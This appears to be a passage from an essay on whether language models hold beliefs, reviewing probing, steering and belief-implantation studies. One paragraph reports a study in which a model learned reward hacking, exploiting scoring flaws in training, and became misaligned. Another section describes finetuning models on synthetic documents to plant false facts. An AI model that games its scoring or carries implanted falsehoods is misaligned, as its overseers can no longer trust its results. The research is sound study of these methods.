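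To steer a model, researchers treat its activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If true statements tend to lie further along some direction than false ones, researchers can add that direction to a false statement's activations, which moves them to where true statements usually lie. If the model was using that direction to track truth, it should now treat the statement as true.

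Any large enough push might disrupt a model, so researchers compare its effect with that of a push of the same size in a random direction. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) makes this comparison on 617 questions, using a direction associated with correct answers. In the model Qwen2-7B, going from the strongest push one way to the strongest the other way changed the results by 9.1 percentage points. A random direction changed them by −0.8 points, which could easily be chance.

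*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) had less success. It found that a probe could predict whether an answer would be correct before the model gave it. It then tried seven methods of choosing a direction to steer along. Steering changed the model's outputs, but none of the seven methods consistently changed its success on new questions. The tests were small, and one used only 12 tasks.

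When an edit fails to change the model's behavior, the model may still use the information. The researchers may have changed the activations along the wrong direction or at the wrong layer, or the model may store a second copy that they did not edit. A successful edit is therefore stronger evidence that the model uses the information than a failed edit is that it doesn't.

### Making a model treat false statements as true

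Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran an early and influential experiment of this kind on Meta's LLaMA-2 models in *The Geometry of Truth*. They first looked for the activations that affected the model's answer. They gave a model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", then ran it on the same text with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one place at a time, and measured how much more likely the model became to answer "TRUE".

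Copying the activations above the city's name had an effect, as one would expect, since they represent which city the statement is about. Copying a group above the end of the sentence also had an effect. The model seemed to store information about the whole statement there, and Marks and Tegmark made their later edits to this group.

They found a direction by taking the average activations for true statements about cities and subtracting the average for false ones. They then added it to the activations for false statements about Spanish vocabulary, such as that "fruta" means "goat". Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". They measured the effect as:

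(D after the edit − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

The result is 0 if the edit does nothing and 1 if the model accepts false statements as confidently as it accepts true ones. For example, if D is normally −0.5 for false statements and 0.5 for true ones, an edit that raises D for false statements to 0.27 has an effect of 0.77. That was the effect in the 13-billion-weight model, and subtracting the direction from true statements had an effect of 0.90, so a direction learned from geography largely reversed the model's judgements about Spanish.

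A more common probe, which uses logistic regression, identified true statements about as accurately. But when Marks and Tegmark steered along its direction, the effect was only 0.13. Logistic regression fits the boundary that best separates true statements from false ones. If truth overlaps with some other feature, the boundary can tilt away from that feature, which keeps the probe accurate but turns it away from the direction that affects the model's answers. In the 70-billion-weight model, the two methods had almost the same effect, 0.58 and 0.55.

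Marks and Tegmark also took a direction from text that stated no facts and differed only in whether its last word was likely or unlikely. That direction had an effect of 0.70 on the smaller model. Nearly all the true statements about Spanish were also more probable as text, so some of the change may have come from making a statement seem more plausible. They add that they cannot distinguish truth from closely related properties, such as being commonly believed, because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements.

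Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements. They found that large models tracked truth well, and that steering the models along directions their probes identified changed their behaviour reliably. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied statements produced directions that worked consistently across topics. Since the requirements can be met to varying degrees, these results favour describing the models as having belief-like representations, though not perfectly coherent ones. Mendozza and Søgaard think these representations fit some standard accounts of belief, including a minimal form of functionalism.

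The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads, the small components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers often say that a head has a certain role if its activations encode the relevant information, removing it damages some behaviour and restoring it repairs the damage. But *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reports that a head can pass these tests and still fail a stricter one. What a head does in one setting may not reliably predict what it does in another.

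### Whether a true-or-false answer shows enough use

Marks and Tegmark's model used the edited activations to label a statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". This is a narrow kind of use, because labelling a statement is close to stating a belief. The prompt was also, in effect, an instruction to consider whether the statement was true, whereas the library assistant has no instruction to consider the closing time when it makes a booking.

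A wider test would edit one fact and check both what the assistant says and what it does. Marking "the library closes at five" as false would be a poor edit because it leaves open whether the library closes earlier or later, and therefore what the assistant should do. Copying activations would allow a clearer prediction. Suppose an assistant normally says "five" and books four o'clock for a user who would rather come at six. Researchers could run the assistant on a copy of the conversation in which the website gives the closing time as seven, then transfer the activations for the closing time into the original conversation.

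| Stated closing time after the edit | Booking after the edit | Most natural explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | Six o'clock | One state guides both the answer and the booking |
| Seven | Four o'clock | The edited state guides answers but not bookings |
| Five | Six o'clock | The edited state guides bookings, and something else guides answers |
| Five | Four o'clock | The edit missed the state, or the model has another copy |

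Researchers would also need to edit something irrelevant, such as the library's telephone number, to check that the bookings don't change after just any edit. This experiment would answer the sceptic who suspects that a model works out its answers and its decisions separately from the same text. Herrmann and Levinstein thought that nobody yet had a comprehensive test of use across many subjects and tasks, and changing labels doesn't provide one.

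### Taking back a wrong answer

Some experiments have studied behaviour beyond labelling. Without being asked, a model sometimes takes back a wrong answer it has just given. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied when this happens in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. In one of their examples, a user asks for a politician born in New York City and the model names Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago.

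Yang and Jia tested only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separate questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" They then let the model continue writing after each wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B took back 26% of its wrong answers in one set of questions and 15% in another. The other two models took back between 1.5% and 13%.

The models might have detected their mistakes without reporting them, or they might not have detected them. To find out, Yang and Jia trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to questions from three unrelated quizzes, then applied them to the activations just after each model's answer. The probes were poor at identifying which of these answers were correct, but much better at predicting which ones the model would take back. At the moment of answering, the models mostly seemed to treat their wrong answers as right, although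 they could supply the facts that refuted them.

Yang and Jia then changed this momentary belief. They subtracted the average activations for incorrect quiz answers from the average for correct ones, then added the resulting direction to the activations at the last token of the model's answer, or subtracted it from them. The model took back more than 70% of its answers when they pushed it towards treating them as incorrect, and almost none when they pushed it the other way. These rates include both correct and wrong answers, so the belief apparently affected the model's behaviour whether or not the belief was accurate.

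The way it did so also looks like the effect of a belief. A model pushed towards "correct" was more likely to stop writing straight after its answer, while one pushed towards "incorrect" tended to add details such as the person's birthplace, which could expose the conflict. People behave similarly when they double-check an answer they doubt and move on from one they don't. The effect also extended from quiz questions to mathematics. Yang and Jia took cases in which Llama 3.1 8B had made a mistake partway through a problem, and pushed it towards "incorrect" at that point. It went on to reach the right answer in 20% of these cases.

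This supports the use criterion in one respect, because the state that guided the model's behaviour was the one active at the time, not the one that appeared in response to a separate question. But it does not show that the model lacked the belief that Clinton was born in Chicago. The probe measured whether the model treated its answer as correct, which is a different proposition. The model may have had that belief and failed to retrieve it, which would be a competence failure. A defender of fragmentation could equally compare the model to Jack, who can say where Beatrice Ogden lives but not who lives in 23-H.

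Yang and Jia also trained models to take back wrong answers and keep correct ones. Afterwards, the models' momentary beliefs matched the facts more closely, so the training seems to have worked partly by changing the beliefs that already controlled this behaviour. Yang and Jia excluded reasoning models, which often correct themselves, so it is unclear how far the results apply to them.

### Separating misuse from ignorance

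An agent can make a bad choice because it doesn't know enough or because it fails to use what it knows. In their maze experiment, Okcu and colleagues tried to measure these failures separately. They used probes to estimate how likely the model thought each situation was, including its own position and whether it had the key. They also inferred how much the model valued each situation by finding the values that made its moves most likely.

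Let q(s) be the probability that the model gives to situation s, and let v(s, a) be the value of where move a would take it from there. If the model makes move m, its expected regret is the sum of two parts:

R = max over a of Σ q(s) × v(s, a) − Σ q(s) × v(s, m)

I = Σ q(s) × (max over a of v(s, a)) − max over a of Σ q(s) × v(s, a)

R, called the belief-action gap, is how much the model loses by not making the best move given its belief. I is how much it would gain, on average, from learning its true situation before it moved.

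Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to the key being on its left and 0.2 to the key being on its right. Moving to the key is worth 1 and moving the other way is worth 0, so going left has an expected value of 0.8 and going right has an expected value of 0.2. If the model goes right, R is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. A model that knew where the key was would always get 1, so I is 1 − 0.8, or 0.2, and the total regret is 0.8. If the model goes left, R is 0 and I is still 0.2. A model that gave each side a probability of 0.5 would have an R of 0 whichever way it went, because its regret would come from ignorance, not from failing to use its belief.

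Okcu and colleagues calculated these amounts for 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They compared the model's move after reasoning with its move when it had no chance to reason.

| Average per decision | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After the model reasoned, its moves fitted its estimated beliefs better, but those beliefs were less definite. The probes found the model's exact position 35% of the time before it reasoned and 13% afterwards. R fell from 0.514 to 0.288 even in the decisions where every probe was right both times, so mistaken probes don't explain the fall.

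The estimated values are a more serious weakness. In situations the researchers had not used for fitting, these values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards. Guessing among four moves would be right 25% of the time. A large R may therefore mean that the model did not use its belief, or that the researchers misestimated its values. R was also lower after reasoning, when the values predicted the moves better, so part of the fall could come from better estimates of the model's values rather than better use of its beliefs.

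The model's activations did contain information about good moves. In a separate maze with four rooms, the researchers fitted the same kind of value model to the moves of a perfect planner, and it predicted those moves 96% of the time. A value model fitted to the language model's own moves predicted them 45% of the time. But as with any probe, some of the 96% accuracy may come from what the value model itself learned from the planner.

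The wall cases avoid the problem of values, because walking into a wall doesn't help the model reach any goal it might have in the maze. All three came from a set of 13 decisions that the researchers chose mainly because something went wrong. The model's correct reports that the way was blocked came from separate runs. In a test on 15 situations, such reports about neighbouring walls were always right, while probes on the model's original activations were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. The three cases suggest that a model can fail to use a fact it can easily state, but they are too few to show how often this happens.

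The model's preferred move changed 682 times during its reasoning in the decisions for which the researchers also had reports about the maze. Only 14 of these changes coincided with any of six reports becoming correct or incorrect. Correcting a mistake about where things were was evidently not the main reason for the changes.

### Editing text and editing activations

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the model's moves directly. When they gave it reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move, it assigned that move a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 and its original move less than 0.17. In another test, they interrupted the model and added a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct. The model always switched to that move if the probability of the move it would otherwise have made was still below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time if that probability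 was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preference in about 10% of cases.

Editing the model's activations had much less effect. The researchers edited activations from the last 12 tokens of reasoning, where a probe could detect fairly well how settled the model was on a move. Steering these activations towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing all of them with activations from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

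This contrast illustrates well the difference between information that can be read from a model and information that controls what it does, but it is weak evidence about belief. The probe measured how settled the model was, and the added sentence stated which move was correct, so neither tested a belief about the maze's layout, such as where a wall was. To test whether a belief about a wall guides a move, the researchers would have to change that belief and see whether the model then avoided the wall or walked into it. The model could also recover its conclusion from the rest of its reasoning, which they had left intact. Okcu and colleagues warn that the failed edits do not show that the model made no use of the information.

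### Facts that researchers put in

It is hard to know where a model learned an ordinary fact, or which other facts led to a given answer. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by teaching the model something false. If the model then designs ovens around the idea that cakes bake at 450°F, it probably didn't get that idea from its original training, since the usual temperature is 350°F.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were plausible technical claims, and some were blatantly false, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Under that law, doubling the distance between two objects would cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter.

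The researchers compared three ways of teaching a model a fact. The first was to state it persuasively in the prompt. The second, mechanistic editing, altered the weights that seemed to connect a subject with a fact about it, for instance to change the baking temperature from 350°F to 450°F. For the third, synthetic document finetuning, they had a language model write 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the fact was true, then trained Llama on these documents mixed with ordinary web pages.

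To test how widely the model applied each fact, they gave it tasks where the fact mattered but was not mentioned. For the cake example, they asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. They also challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false, asking it to find errors in a text that relied on the fact, and having another model argue against the fact over four turns.

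| Method | Using the fact in tasks and inferences | Keeping the fact under challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Stating it in the prompt | Usually, except for blatantly false facts | Often gives it up |
| Mechanistic editing | Seldom | Does badly |
| Training on synthetic documents | Usually, except for blatantly false facts | Usually, with more failures on blatantly false facts |

Mechanistic editing often changed one consequence of a fact but not others. A model in that state comes close to just reciting the fact, since it can repeat an edited temperature, for example, without drawing conclusions from it.

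The prompted models are a harder case for the use criterion. They used the fact to write code and make estimates, as a believer would, but often dropped it when challenged. They may be like a student who accepts a premise to solve a homework problem and then puts it aside, in which case using a claim in several tasks is not enough for belief without some stability. But a model that drops a claim may still have believed it. Someone who has seen a lifetime of recipes for baking cakes at 350°F might believe a single note that gives 450°F until someone gives her a reason to doubt it.

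Resistance to challenge is also ambiguous evidence of belief. Models trained on the documents often argued back and cited supporting details that the researchers had invented. This shows that the false claim had become connected to other information, but a believer should also be able to change her mind in response to a good argument. Making Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not make it more likely to reject its false beliefs. In one example, it recalled that 350°F was the common advice and still settled on 450°F.

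The model with the inverse cube law behaved less consistently. It used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when it had to criticise a text that stated it. This is the reverse of the library case, because the model relied on a claim that it would reject in another context. Its problem-solving is evidence that it believed the law, while its criticism is evidence against this. An in-between description fits well, as does an access table with separate rows for solving problems and finding errors.

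Slocum and colleagues also applied ordinary truth probes to the models' activations. The probes usually marked the taught facts as true, both in the prompted models and in those trained on documents. Since the prompted models abandoned the facts so readily, this result is not enough to show a firm belief. The researchers then trained stricter probes on Llama 3.1 8B to find any single direction that separated taught falsehoods from true statements. These identified most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents. A difference in the activations need not mean disbelief, because the probes may have responded to words expressing surprise, which were more common in the documents than in ordinary web pages.

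A belief can pass many such tests and still not have the effect researchers want. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Learning to do this can lead to emergent misalignment. The study used synthetic documents to teach a model a belief meant to prevent that, and tested the belief with many of Slocum and colleagues' measures. It also asked the model to judge the examples of reward hacking it would later be trained on. The model still became misaligned after training on them.

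### Beliefs taught through reactions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, taught language models beliefs without stating them. They drew on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a few core beliefs about oneself shape how a person interprets and responds to events. They had the language model GPT-4o write short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone with one of six core beliefs: that they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of each. For each belief, they then trained a separate version of each of ten models on about 340 reactions.

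The models answered a questionnaire that described situations and offered six replies, one for each belief. Before training, they chose the reply for any given belief in a sixth of cases on average. After training, they chose the reply for the trained belief in 31% to 41% of cases, even on kinds of questions that the training had not covered, such as why something happened or what the speaker would do next.

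A questionnaire still measures what a model says, so the researchers also tried unrelated tasks. Three of the models, from different families, provided the main evidence. The version trained to be "incapable" chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" version on factual questions that both could answer correctly. Without that option, the two versions answered about the same number of questions correctly. So the training, which included no factual questions, had changed whether the models offered what they knew. Models trained to be "worthless" were also less likely to state a need of their own than those trained to be "worthy".

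The researchers predicted these effects on behaviour from the belief in advance, so the effects are the kind of evidence the use criterion requires. They also matter for interpreting a mismatch. An "incapable" model that says "I don't know" may have the answer but withhold it because of a belief about itself, in which case an observer who took the reply at face value would wrongly conclude that the model lacked the knowledge.

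A model that was only playing a part could behave in much the same way as one trained to hold a belief. When Wu and colleagues described the belief in a prompt instead of training the model to hold it, they reproduced the effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. The trained beliefs persisted when a prompt told the model to be a helpful assistant, although their effect on the questionnaire answers was smaller. This is some evidence that the beliefs were more than a role. The researchers did not test whether the beliefs would survive evidence against them. They use "belief" only for a pattern of responses and make no claim about experience.

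Models trained to be "unlovable" showed no clear sign of the belief in their behaviour. They expected somewhat worse treatment from others, but training on the other negative beliefs had nearly as much effect. The training may never have given them a distinct belief about being unlovable, because on the questionnaire it raised their choice of "worthless" replies by 13.7 percentage points and "unlovable" replies by only 9.5. It is therefore too early to say that the models had the belief but did not use it.
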